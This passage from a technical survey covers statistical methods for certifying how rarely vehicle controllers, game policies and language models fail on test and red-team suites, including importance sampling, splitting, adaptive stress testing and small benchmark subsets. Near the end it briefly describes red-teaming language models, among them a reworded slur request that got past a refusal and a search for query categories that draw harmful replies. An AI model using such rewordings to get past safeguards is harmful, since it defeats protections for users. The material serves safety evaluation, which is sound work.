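The correction in step 2 is a form of *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to decide how much margin to leave around a new prediction. The correction limits the share of states where the surrogate is wrong but the score is too low to flag them. The final limit is the sum of this limit and the usual one from the number of picks. All the limits below hold with about 90% confidence, much lower than in the flight example.

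| State variables that differ between scenarios | Pool | Calibration runs | Limit on wrong predictions | Part of the limit due to calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 112 | 9.9–10% | 8% |
| 3 | 4,000 | 93 | 16.9–17.2% | 15% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 112 | 21.2% | 20% |

Most of the limit comes from the calibration step. Picking fewer states would hardly improve it, and a stricter calibration would need more runs.

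The settings also largely determine the number of rounds. The highest scores start close to 1, and the algorithm multiplies the scores by 0.95 each round because otherwise it would never stop. With two variables, the highest score drops below 0.3 after about 37 rounds if the surrogate is by then wrong on at most four of the 112 calibration states, in which case the correction doubles the scores. Adding the 112 calibration runs and the 40 runs for the first surrogate gives a total of about 190 runs for a pool of 4,000. This may be why choosing states at random took about as many runs as choosing them near the boundary, although the boundary method usually gave a more accurate surrogate.

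Deglurkar and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones by Lin and Bansal, which adjust a single cut-off on a learned safety score. One had a limit of 5% in every experiment, and the other had limits between 0.3% and 1.5% in its tightest version, which used the most runs. These limits cover only unsafe states wrongly marked as safe, while the new method also counts safe states wrongly marked as unsafe. In most comparisons, the new method used fewer runs and balanced the two kinds of error better.

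An ordinary random test might give a stronger certificate with the same amount of testing. If the developer trained the surrogate without the 112 calibration states and then found four errors on them, the 90% upper confidence limit on the error rate would be about 7%. The method's main benefit therefore seems to be choosing useful training states.

Each experiment used only ten random seeds, which weakens the results. Deglurkar and colleagues also counted a seed as failed if it took more than 70 rounds and compared the methods only on the successful seeds, so the results do not show how the method performs when training goes badly.

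The other weakness is that the algorithm uses the same calibration set in every round. The conformal guarantee assumes that the surrogate is independent of the calibration states, but the calibration states affect which states the algorithm picks and when it stops. Deglurkar and colleagues argue that this dependence is weak because the surrogate never trains on the calibration states. But the algorithm tends to stop when the surrogate does well on the calibration states, which is also when they are most likely to understate the surrogate's errors. Drawing 112 new calibration states in each of 37 rounds would remove the problem but take 4,144 runs, more than running the entire pool.

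### Tuning and certifying on the same scenarios

Pick-to-Learn lets a developer train and certify on the same pool only because it counts every scenario that influenced the policy. If the pool influences the policy in any other way, the count is too low.

In the flight example, suppose the developer finishes the loop and restarts it with the final policy (ρ = 7.59, ν = −4.55). The first check finds no failures, so the loop picks no records, and the limit falls from 4.8% to 3.5%. The policy and the records are the same as before, but the count no longer includes the two records that shaped the policy. A developer could do this with a policy that had memorised all 400 records and get the same 3.5%, whatever its real failure rate.

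Tuning the loop has a similar effect. A developer might try 20 training methods on the same pool and report the one with the fewest picks. Each certificate is wrong with probability at most β, so the probability that at least one is wrong can be as high as 20β. If β is 5%, that is 100%, so there is no guarantee. The developer can correct for this by dividing β by 20, which raises the limit in the flight example only from 4.8% to 5.7%. But the correction requires an honest list of everything the developer might have reported, which isn't possible if the developer looks at the failed flights, changes the method in response and keeps no record.

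Tuning on separate data is safer. In *Certified Stochastic Control via Covariance Steering with Pick-to-Learn*, Kong, Donovan and colleagues (2026) recommend using one batch of simulator runs to choose the loop's settings, then fixing them and drawing new batches for the certificate. They tested their method on a simulated spacecraft landing in which the strength of gravity was uncertain. The original controller, which came from a simplified model, should have failed at most 5% of the time, but it failed in 9.6% of 1,000 new simulated landings.

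Kong and colleagues ran the loop on 100 scenarios, then 200, and so on, until the limit fell below 5%. With 600 scenarios it was 4.9% at a stated confidence of 99.9%, and the new controller failed 3.1% of the same 1,000 landings. They say that choosing the best of several limits requires a correction to β, but that stopping at the first one below the target does not. But stopping this way also depends on the results. With six chances to stop, each with an error probability of up to 0.1%, the standard argument supports only 99.4% confidence.

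## Does letting past results choose the next scenario beat random choice?

*Adaptive testing* uses past results to choose which scenario to run next. Unlike Pick-to-Learn, it doesn't use them to change the policy. Adaptive testing often finds failures many times faster than random choice, but it isn't necessarily better at showing how few failures remain.

Suppose 100 of the 100,000 red-team prompts fail, though the auditor doesn't know this. The auditor trains a surrogate on earlier test results to predict which prompts will fail. It flags 1,000 prompts, including 90 of the 100 failures. The auditor can do 2,000 runs, and uses 1,000 on the flagged prompts and 1,000 on random prompts from the other 99,000.

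With only ten failures among those 99,000 prompts, the random runs find none 90% of the time. Finding none rules out 295 or more failures there with 95% confidence, so the auditor knows of 90 failures and has to allow for up to 294 more. An auditor who ignored the surrogate and ran 2,000 random prompts would find about two failures, but could set a smaller upper limit on the total.

| | 1,000 flagged and 1,000 others | 2,000 at random |
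|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 90 | 2 |
| Further failures possible, at 95% confidence | 294 | 310 |
| Limit on the total | 384 | 312 |

A better surrogate would not lower the limit on total failures. If it had flagged all 100 failures, the limit would rise to 394, because the random runs still could not rule out 294 more. The auditor can't infer anything about the other prompts from the surrogate's success on the flagged ones without knowing something about how often it misses failures.

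Running the flagged prompts can beat random choice when the budget is larger. With 3,000 runs, the auditor could check the 1,000 flagged prompts and 2,000 others. If the others all passed, the limit would be 236, compared with 255 for 3,000 random runs that showed three failures. Running every flagged prompt removes all uncertainty about that group, and with a large enough budget this outweighs having fewer runs for the other prompts.

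### Weighting the results

*Importance sampling* uses the surrogate to choose scenarios more efficiently while still estimating the failure rate of the whole suite. The auditor picks each scenario at random, but gives suspicious ones a higher chance. Each result then counts for less if its scenario had a higher chance of selection. If p(s) is the scenario's chance under ordinary random choice and q(s) is its chance under the new scheme, the estimated failure rate after n runs is

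(1/n) Σ [p(s)/q(s)] × c(s)

where c(s) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions. The scheme picks scenario s with probability q(s) and multiplies its result c(s) by p(s)/q(s), so on average the scenario contributes p(s) × c(s), just as in ordinary sampling. This works only if q(s) is above zero for every scenario the policy could fail.

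In the running example, suppose each draw has an even chance of coming from the flagged group or the rest. A flagged prompt is then 50 times as likely to be picked as under ordinary sampling, so its weight is 0.02. Every other prompt has a weight of 1.98. On average, the flagged group contributes 0.5 × 9% × 0.02, or 0.09%, and the rest contributes 0.01%. These add up to the true failure rate of 0.1%.

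With 2,000 draws, the standard error falls from 71 failing prompts under ordinary sampling to 33. Ordinary sampling would need more than four times as many runs to match that precision. The ten failures that the surrogate missed, a tenth of all failures, cause 92% of the remaining variance.

The best q depends on whether results are random. If each scenario always gives the same result, the ideal q would pick only failures, but the auditor would have to know them in advance. When a policy can both pass and fail the same scenario, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) shows that the chance of selecting a scenario should be proportional to the square root of its failure probability. A scenario the policy fails 1% of the time should be picked a tenth as often as one it always fails, assuming both are equally common.

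### When the surrogate overlooks a region

Suppose the auditor trusts the surrogate more and takes only 1% of draws from the unflagged prompts. Each of those draws then has a weight of 99. In 2,000 draws, the auditor has a 0.2% chance of hitting one of the ten unflagged failures, so the estimate will almost always be close to 90 failures. If the auditor does hit one, that single run adds 4,950 failures to the estimate. The true standard error is 223, three times that of ordinary sampling, but an auditor who calculates it from the data will usually get a much smaller number.

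The estimate could also be badly wrong without any warning. If the unflagged group had 1,000 failures instead of ten, there would still be an 82% chance that the test found none of them. The auditor would then report about 90 failures when the true number was 1,090. The method is still unbiased because rare, huge overestimates balance the usual underestimates, but they balance only over many runs, and an auditor normally runs the test once.

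*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and studies it for rare outputs of language models. The goal is to make every kind of harmful output more likely by a similar factor, not just to make harmful outputs more common overall, so that no single output gets an enormous weight.

An auditor can limit the damage by setting a minimum chance of selection for every scenario, which caps the weights and makes it possible to calculate a confidence limit. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) discusses general inequalities that give such a limit for any finite number of weighted samples. The simplest, Hoeffding's inequality, adds W × √(ln(1/β)/(2n)) to the estimate, where W is the largest weight, n is the number of draws and 1 − β is the confidence level. With a largest weight of 1.98, 2,000 draws and 95%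 confidence, it adds 5.4 percentage points, so an auditor who estimated about 90 failures could certify only that there are no more than about 5,500. Other inequalities take the variance into account and can give lower limits, but the variance depends mostly on the failures that the surrogate missed.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

*Multilevel splitting*, also called subset simulation, needs a margin instead of a surrogate. The tester runs 1,000 random scenarios, keeps the 100 with the lowest margins, and makes small random changes to them to get 1,000 new scenarios that are at least as close to failure. The tester repeats this until many of the scenarios fail. Because each stage keeps a tenth of the scenarios, reaching failure in six stages gives an estimated failure rate of (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. This takes about 6,000 runs, whereas a million random runs would produce one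 failure on average. According to *SCARCE* (2026), the number of runs grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the failure rate, instead of with 1/p itself. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026), which uses the method for a different purpose, traces it to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris.

The random changes have to preserve the original distribution of scenarios, or the estimate will be wrong. The method also works badly if the margin drops suddenly where failures begin, because low margins elsewhere then don't lead towards the failures. Pass-or-fail results can't guide it. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), engineers who test driving systems said they already used similar techniques, but that scenarios with many variables were a key limitation.

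Researchers have recently applied splitting to language models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses it to estimate the chance of increasingly severe replies over a fixed distribution of prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the small changes to the model's internal activations instead of the text. Its estimate is unbiased only to the extent that a fitted distribution of activations matches the real one.

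### Searching for likely crashes

*Adaptive stress testing* is meant to find failures. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes it as a game in which a reinforcement-learning program controls the environment. At each step, the program chooses a disturbance, such as an error in a sensor reading, and the simulator returns how likely that disturbance was and whether the system failed. The program earns more reward for causing a failure with likely disturbances than with unlikely ones.

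*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied this to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision, which the researchers reported to the developers. The results became part of the case for certifying ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning used less computation than an earlier tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur.

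The reward can also lead the search away from failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out that the program may learn to choose only likely disturbances and never cause a crash. Testers often prevent this by also rewarding the program for getting the car close to a pedestrian, but some problems have no such obvious hint. Koren and Kochenderfer used a search method designed for problems with few hints, and it found failures in pedestrian-crossing scenarios that other reinforcement-learning methods could not solve.

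Until recently, most of these tests used simple driving programs. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of the car's position. The researchers compared random noise with adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling. Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly trains a generator on the 30% of noise sequences that brought the vehicles closest together.

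| Method | Runs in the final test | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

Both adaptive methods found collisions that random testing missed, but they had already used 1,000 runs for training. Stress testing also caused collisions in most of its training runs. However, its collisions mostly followed similar patterns and required noise that was much less likely than the noise behind collisions from diffusion-based sampling. Of the nine collisions in the diffusion method's final test, Warner and colleagues classed five as planner failures and four as unavoidable because the truck could not have braked hard enough.

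The program chose the noise to cause crashes, so the 94.6% is not the truck's crash rate. The 2,000 random runs show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is at most 0.15% for this scenario and noise model. The adaptive results show that the rate isn't zero, but without weights they don't lower that limit.

Results also depended heavily on the settings. In preliminary tests of adaptive stress testing, the program caused a collision in 96% of runs at the default learning rate but only 3% at two other learning rates. A tester who used one of those two rates would find far fewer collisions and might not realise it.

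### Estimating crash rates

Uesato and colleagues measured how much adaptive testing helps with each goal. In a racing simulator, they tested a car that failed if it hit a wall. They also tested a simulated humanoid that failed if it fell. The humanoid fell too rarely to train a surrogate on its failures, so they trained the surrogate on results from earlier, weaker versions of the same policies, which failed more often. They assumed that the final versions would fail in related ways.

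To search for a failure, they drew a batch of random starting conditions and ran the one the surrogate predicted would be most dangerous. To estimate the failure rate, they used the surrogate for importance sampling and counted how many runs it took for the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

| Task | Runs to find a failure, random | Adaptive | Runs to estimate the rate, random | Adaptive |
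|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The surrogate made finding a failure roughly 200 times faster for the car and 3,000 times faster for the humanoid, but it made estimating the failure rate only about 14 and 34 times faster. A search can find a failure by reaching just one dangerous region, while a good estimate of the rate has to cover all of them. The numbers for finding a failure are medians over five versions of each policy.

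The estimate also helps in choosing between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy, and 36 had no failures in random testing, so random testing couldn't rank those 36. The version chosen by importance sampling was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates because they had also run each policy millions of times at random. An auditor with a smaller budget could not, and might get an estimate that is too low if the surrogate overlooks some failures. The researchers suggest also running an ordinary random test and using its estimate if it finds at least several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs compared with random testing alone, but it doesn't correct a low importance-sampling estimate when the random test finds no failures.

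*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used importance sampling in traffic. Most of the simulated cars behaved like cars in recorded traffic, but at selected moments a neural network could make some of them cut in or brake in front of the car under test. To train the network, the researchers discarded all moments when a crash was unlikely, which removed 99.3% of the data in one experiment.

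On a simulated two-lane motorway, the tested car crashed in about one in six million ordinary 400-metre drives. In the adversarial traffic it crashed in about one in 300, and each crash counted for much less in the estimate. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million ordinary drives, enough for about 30 crashes, but only 91,000 drives on average in the adversarial traffic. When Feng and colleagues used the same traffic, without retraining it, on a second driving model, testing was still about 1,000 times faster than with ordinary drives.

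They compared the results with 234 million ordinary simulated drives and found similar rates for each type of crash. This check matters because another way of training the network gave estimates that were too low. They then drove a real car among virtual traffic on two test tracks and reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other. Ordinary testing would have needed more than 20 million drives on each track, so checking the track estimates that way would be impractical.

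The study varied the movements of other vehicles and the layout of the road, but not conditions such as weather. Its crash rates therefore describe the traffic in the simulation, and anyone applying them to real roads has to assume the simulation is accurate.

### Estimating more common errors

The gains are smaller when failures are common. *Active testing* estimates a model's average error when checking each answer is expensive, for example because an expert has to grade it. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, train a surrogate to predict the error on every question, then pick questions with probability proportional to the predicted error. They never pick the same question twice, so the weights need a correction that depends on how many questions remain. For the mth of M questions from a suite of N, the weight is

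1 + [(N−M)/(N−m)] × [1/((N−m+1)q) − 1]

where q is the probability of picking that question at that step. If every remaining question is equally likely, q is 1/(N−m+1) and the weight is 1. With the even split between flagged and unflagged prompts, the weights for the first of 2,000 picks would be about 0.04 and 1.96, close to the ordinary importance-sampling weights of 0.02 and 1.98.

On two sets of small images, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many graded answers as random testing to reach the same precision. On a harder set with 100 categories, they needed about half as many. When they chose images the same way but left out the weights, they clearly overestimated the error.

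A bad surrogate can make active testing worse than random testing. In one experiment, Kossen and colleagues used an image classifier's own uncertainty to predict its errors. Because the classifier was sometimes confident and wrong, the method rarely picked some of the classifier's worst mistakes, and the estimate was less precise than with random choice. The best surrogate in that experiment was a random forest, a different kind of model that needs less compute, because it made different mistakes from the classifier. They also gave every question a minimum chance of selection to limit the weights.

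For large language models, retraining the surrogate after each answer can take too much compute. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) instead puts a few randomly chosen examples in the surrogate's prompt and doesn't update the surrogate afterwards. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) uses easily computed predictions to pick the questions, then uses them again in the estimate. It averages the predicted errors over the whole suite and corrects that average with the graded answers. The estimate remains unbiased even if the predictions are poor, though the method may then save little work.

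### Stopping early

Adaptive testers also tend to stop as soon as the results look good enough, which makes an ordinary 95% bound unreliable. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated a ranking of six equally good models and checked the results 200 times during each simulation. Ordinary methods made an error in 30% to 51% of simulations, despite a stated error rate of 5%. With a single check planned in advance, they made errors in less than 4% of simulations. A method designed for repeated checking made errors in 1.6% of simulations with 200 checks.

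One such test works like a series of bets. Suppose the auditor wants to show that a policy's failure rate is below 1%. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that the rate is 1% or more. After each random run, the auditor multiplies the money by how much likelier the result would be at a failure rate of 0.1% than at 1%:

- After a pass, multiply by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009.
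- After a failure, multiply by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

The auditor can stop and issue the certificate as soon as the money reaches 20. If the failure rate is 1% or more, the bets don't make money on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, or 5%, however often the auditor checks.

With the betting rule, the money reaches 20 after 332 runs if there are no failures, 587 if there is one, and 842 if there are two. Tests whose length is fixed in advance take 299, 473 and 628 runs, respectively. But the betting rule lets an auditor who sees an unexpected failure continue the test.

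Other rules can be far more expensive. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a confidence interval that also stays valid at every step. After n runs, it extends on either side of the observed failure rate by

√(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n))

where δ is the allowed chance of error. Certifying a failure rate below 1% with this interval at 95% confidence takes about 32,300 clean runs, because the formula doesn't take advantage of how little the results vary when failures are rare.

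These rules assume that each run is a random draw from the suite. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) covers what an auditor can conclude when choosing cases more freely. It starts from the claim that the model does well enough on every group of cases above a certain size. The auditor can choose a different group each time, for any reason, but must then draw a case from it at random.

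Suppose the claim is that the model passes at least 90% of cases in every such group, and the auditor bets that it passes only 60%. Each failure multiplies the auditor's money by 0.4/0.1, or 4, and each pass multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. Three failures in a row multiply it by 64, so the auditor can stop and conclude that at least one group has a pass rate below 90%. In some experiments, Zhou and colleagues reached a conclusion after only 20 cases.

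If the money never reaches 20, that doesn't prove every group is fine, because the auditor may have chosen the wrong groups. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a second test for the claim that the auditor's strategy will find a weak group. Rejecting this claim shows only that the model passed this particular audit. The result applies to all groups only if the strategy would eventually settle on a weak group whenever one exists. Their proof covers what happens as the number of runs grows without limit, so it doesn't show how many runs would be enough.

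*CELEUS* (2026) combines a surrogate with early stopping. It uses predictions to guide the choice of cases and builds intervals for the average error that stay valid throughout the test.

### Dividing the suite into groups

Software testers have long argued about a simpler question, whether *partition testing* finds more bugs than choosing inputs at random. In partition testing, the tester divides all possible inputs into groups, such as one for each function of the program, and runs some from each. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the disagreement to two textbooks from the late 1970s. One called random testing "probably the poorest" method, while the other recommended it for the final test of a program.

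In 1984, Duran and Ntafos compared partition testing with random testing in simulations and experiments. Partition testing was only slightly better, so they concluded that random testing could be the better choice if dividing up the inputs took much work. Hamlet and Taylor expected a larger difference and varied the experiment in 1990, but got similar results. Weyuker and Jeng explained the finding mathematically in 1991. Partition testing does well if the failures are concentrated in one group that the tester samples often enough, but it can do much worse than random testing if they are in a group that the tester neglects.

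An auditor can divide a suite into the prompts the surrogate flags and the rest. Suppose there are again 100 failures and the auditor has 100 runs. The table shows the chance of finding at least one failure with a good surrogate and with a useless one.

| How the auditor chooses 100 prompts | 90 failures are flagged | No failures are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole suite | 9.5% | 9.5% |
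| 1 flagged, 99 others | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| 50 flagged, 50 others | 99.1% | 4.9% |

The second row uses *proportional sampling*, in which each group gets the same share of runs as its share of the suite. This never does worse than random testing, wherever the failures are. If group i has failure rate θᵢ and gets nᵢ of the n runs, the chance of finding no failure is the product of (1−θᵢ)ⁿⁱ over all groups. The nth root of this product is a weighted geometric mean of the groups' pass rates. A geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary mean with the same weights, which under proportional sampling is the whole suite's pass rate, 1−θ. The chance of finding no failure is therefore at most (1−θ)ⁿ, which is the chance under random testing.

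This also means the zero-failure formula still works. An auditor who runs 299 prompts in proportion to the size of each group and sees no failures can claim a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. An auditor who runs 150 flagged prompts and 149 others can't make the same claim, because the failures might all be in the undersampled group.

Chen and colleagues also report a proof that proportional sampling is the only way to divide runs between groups that never does worse than random testing, whatever the program. The proof assumes that the groups don't overlap and that the tester chooses at random within each group, with repeats allowed. Exact proportions are often impossible, since a group's share might come to 2.4 runs. They then recommend running one input from each group and repeatedly taking the next from whichever group has had the smallest share of its inputs tested. This can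 do slightly worse than random testing in unlucky cases.

A tester with good information can do better than proportional sampling, despite its guarantee. In the table, proportional sampling protects against a useless surrogate but gives up nearly all the benefit of an accurate one. In an experiment with errors planted in published programs, a version of proportional sampling with equal-sized groups and one run from each improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) defended partition testing more strongly, arguing that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency were wrong.

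Whether a systematic method beats random testing can also depend on how long it takes to choose each test. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* calculates how fast a systematic method must be when the goal is to show that a program works correctly on 90% of its inputs. If random testing takes 10 milliseconds per input, even an ideal systematic method must take less than 41 milliseconds per input, or random testing is expected to reach the goal first.

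## What can be certified about a language model on red-team prompts?

Random sampling works on prompts as it does on any other suite, so 299 random runs without a failure still support the 1% claim. Certifying more than that is harder for a language model than for a vehicle controller, because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two prompts, suites contain many near-copies, the same prompt can get different replies, and the grader is often another model, which makes mistakes.

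Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Shield*, show how much measured coverage depends on the choice of distance cut-off. They generated test prompts from AI companies' safety policies and measured how much of ten existing prompt sets the new prompts covered. They converted each prompt into a list of numbers and counted an old prompt as covered if a new one lay within the cut-off. For one set, SOS-Bench, coverage rose from 8.9% with a cut-off of 0.4 to 54.2% with 0.5 and 94.9% with 0.6, so an auditor could report almost any coverage by choosing the cut-off.

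Even a small change in wording can change the result. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) ran prompts before and after making small changes to them. Claude Opus 4.8 refused a request for slurs against one ethnic group but answered a reworded request about another, and both results recurred in four repeats.

Near-copies can make a suite look broader than it is. If 90,000 of the 100,000 prompts are versions of one request that the model always refuses, the model can fail half of the other 10,000 and still pass 95% of the suite. Lu and colleagues give less weight to prompts with close neighbours because a cluster of near-copies would otherwise dominate their coverage score.

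The earlier examples held the random seed constant, but users get a newly sampled reply each time. A prompt that produces a harmful reply once in 100 attempts passes a single run 99% of the time and passes 100 runs in a row 37% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that one prompt fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 clean replies. Doing this for every prompt in the suite would take about 30 million replies.

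The auditor can avoid this by making a claim about the average reply. Each run uses a random prompt and a fresh reply, and 299 clean runs show that fewer than 1% of such replies are harmful. This claim doesn't distinguish a suite where 1% of the prompts always produce a harmful reply from one where every prompt does so 1% of the time. For a fixed number of runs, one reply to each of many prompts gives a more precise average than several replies to each of a few.

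### Small test sets chosen from earlier models' results

Developers run the same suites on one model after another, so they have tables showing which models passed which questions. Several methods use such a table to pick a few questions that predict a new model's score on the whole suite.

Many of these methods use *item response theory*, which comes from the study of human exams. It gives each model an ability a, and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination c. The probability of a correct answer is

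1 / (1 + exp(b − c·a))

A model with ability 0 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question with difficulty 0. If the question's discrimination is 3, a model with ability 0.5 has an 82% chance. If its discrimination is 0.3, the same model has only a 54% chance, so the answer is weak evidence of ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that even some strong models fail such questions. The formula also works with several abilities, and a and c are then lists of numbers.

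Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used this approach to cut MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100:

1. Estimate every question's difficulty and discrimination from the earlier models' results.
2. Sort the questions into 100 clusters with similar values, and pick the question closest to the centre of each.
3. Run the new model on those 100 questions and estimate its ability.
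4. Use the formula to predict its results on all the other questions, and average the predictions with the real results.

The average error was just under two percentage points, while with 100 random questions it would be about four points for a model that gets half of them right. The 100 real answers make up 0.7% of the average in step 4, so the estimate consists almost entirely of predictions. A refined version also uses a second average, with each picked question weighted by the size of its cluster.

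Later methods need less data or fewer runs. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) also uses which wrong option a model chose. It gets useful question parameters from only five earlier models and comes close to its full performance with about 40 multiple-choice questions. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) considers how much each question costs to run, which cuts evaluation costs by more than 80%.

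Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, predict a model's total score without item response theory. They pick questions whose results are closely related to the total score but not to each other, then fit a formula that predicts the total from the results on those questions and on pairs of them. With data from 30 earlier models and 5% of the questions, this predicted scores more accurately than tinyBenchmarks. It did poorly with data from very few earlier models.

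Random choice performs well compared with other methods. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 70 benchmarks. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | Text, 2% of questions | Text, 10% | Text, 20% | Agent tasks, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tinyBenchmarks | 7.5 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| Random choice | 7.4 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
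| BestRand | 6.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 4.8 |

BestRand, the paper's own method, draws many random subsets from a large pool of questions and runs a few existing models on the whole pool. It then keeps the subset on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the pool.

This helps because language models tend to fail the same questions, so an unusually easy subset raises all their scores. Ling and colleagues show that testing more models doesn't remove this error. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the subset has 100, each model's results have a standard deviation of 0.45 and the correlation between models is 0.3. By their formula, the shared error has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, however many models are tested. About one random subset in 20 would shift the average score by more than 4.6 points.

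BestRand's subset is no longer a simple random sample, so an auditor can't use the 299-run rule on it.

### Why a good average can miss rare failures

An error of two percentage points is small for an exam score but large for a safety claim. On a suite of 100,000 red-team prompts, it amounts to 2,000 prompts. A model that fails 100 prompts passes 99.9% of the suite, and one that fails 1,000 passes 99%, so a method with a two-point error can't reliably tell them apart.

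Choosing prompts for the information they provide makes this worse. In item response theory, a prompt gives c²p(1−p) information about ability, where c is the prompt's discrimination and p is the chance of passing. For a given c, this is highest when p is 50%, and a prompt that a model passes 99.9% of the time gives only 1/250 as much information as one it passes half the time. A method that selects for information will therefore tend to leave out the prompts where failures are rare.

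Clustering questions by their past results has a similar problem. Suppose every earlier model passed the same 60,000 prompts. These prompts have identical records, so they end up in one cluster with one representative. If the new model fails 50 of them, it will almost certainly pass the representative, and the estimate will miss all 50 failures. In the unlikely case that the representative is one of the 50, the estimate will count all 60,000 prompts as failures.

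Some methods choose each question based on the model's earlier answers. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites work in which this cut the number of questions by up to 90%, but notes that such methods typically need question parameters in advance, which may not exist for safety-critical tasks.

The estimate can also be wrong if a new model is unlike the earlier ones. Suppose a cluster contains 50 law questions and 50 chemistry questions, because earlier models that passed the law questions also passed the chemistry ones, and its representative is a law question. A model trained for law might pass all the law questions and fail all the chemistry ones. The cluster's estimated pass rate would then be 100%, when the true rate is 50%. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that clustering by past results can be unreliable for specialised models.

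### Preparing for the hardest policy to assess

*Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) presents RPOSST, a method meant to protect against policies that are hard to assess. RPOSST is for game-playing policies, but it uses the same kind of table of earlier results. It picks a few test cases and weights them so that a policy's weighted average score on them predicts its score on the full suite.

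Suppose test case A predicts the scores of two earlier policies perfectly but is off by 0.6 for a third, while case B is off by 0.25 for all three. Case A has a lower average error (0.2) but a higher maximum error. A tester who fears that future policies will resemble the third should choose B.

RPOSST finds such tests by playing a game over many rounds. In each round, the tester chooses cases and weights, and the computer randomly draws N pairs. Each pair combines an earlier policy with a way of weighting the full suite, since designers may later decide that some cases matter more. An opponent keeps the k pairs with the largest errors, and the tester adjusts the weights to reduce the average of those errors, which is its loss. The loss is an ordinary average over all the pairs when k equals N, and is close to the worst case when k is 1 and N is 100.

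Morrill and colleagues prove that the gap between the resulting test and the best possible test with the same number of cases shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Even the best possible test can be poor if a few cases can't represent the suite.

The guarantee extends to a new policy only if that policy's results are a weighted average of the earlier policies' results. Its error is then no larger than the same weighted average of their errors. If the new policy fails a case that every earlier policy passed, its results can't be such an average, so the guarantee doesn't apply to new kinds of failure.

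In the most realistic experiment, the policies raced against each other in the video game Gran Turismo 7. The test cases were 46 opponents, and RPOSST reduced them to two. Morrill and colleagues hid a random fifth of the policies from the method, repeated this 100 times, and got the same two opponents in 90% of the repeats. One of them won about half its races, and the other was weak and helped identify the worst policies. Testing against these two identified the same three strongest policies as testing against all 46.

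RPOSST also roughly matched or beat simpler methods on data from two poker competitions and a simple passing game. But every method had larger errors in a version of the racing test that penalised collisions. Building the table requires running the earlier policies on every case, so the method saves runs only on later policies.

### Searching for bad categories

An auditor who cares about rare failures can search for groups of prompts where failures are common. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that searches for categories described in plain words, such as prompts in Chinese that ask about family roles. The aim is to find categories that ordinary users might fall into by accident, because a search for single prompts tends to find strange wordings that nobody would type.

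One language model proposes categories of user queries, and another writes realistic queries within a category. Both were trained on 1.4 million public user queries. A third model, the grader, scores how badly each reply breaks a given principle, such as not supporting illegal behaviour. A category's score is the average over 16 queries.

One of the two search methods uses reinforcement learning to train the first model to propose categories with higher scores. The other keeps the five highest-scoring queries, has a language model describe what they have in common, and tests new queries that fit all or part of that description. It also tries random categories so that the search doesn't settle too early.

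Each search sent 102,400 queries to the model under test. The table shows the average score of the best category found over three repeats, for two of the 12 principles. Higher scores mean worse behaviour, and scores are comparable only within a principle.

| Model and principle | Random categories | Reinforcement learning | Repeated description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no support for AI supremacy | 2.9 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
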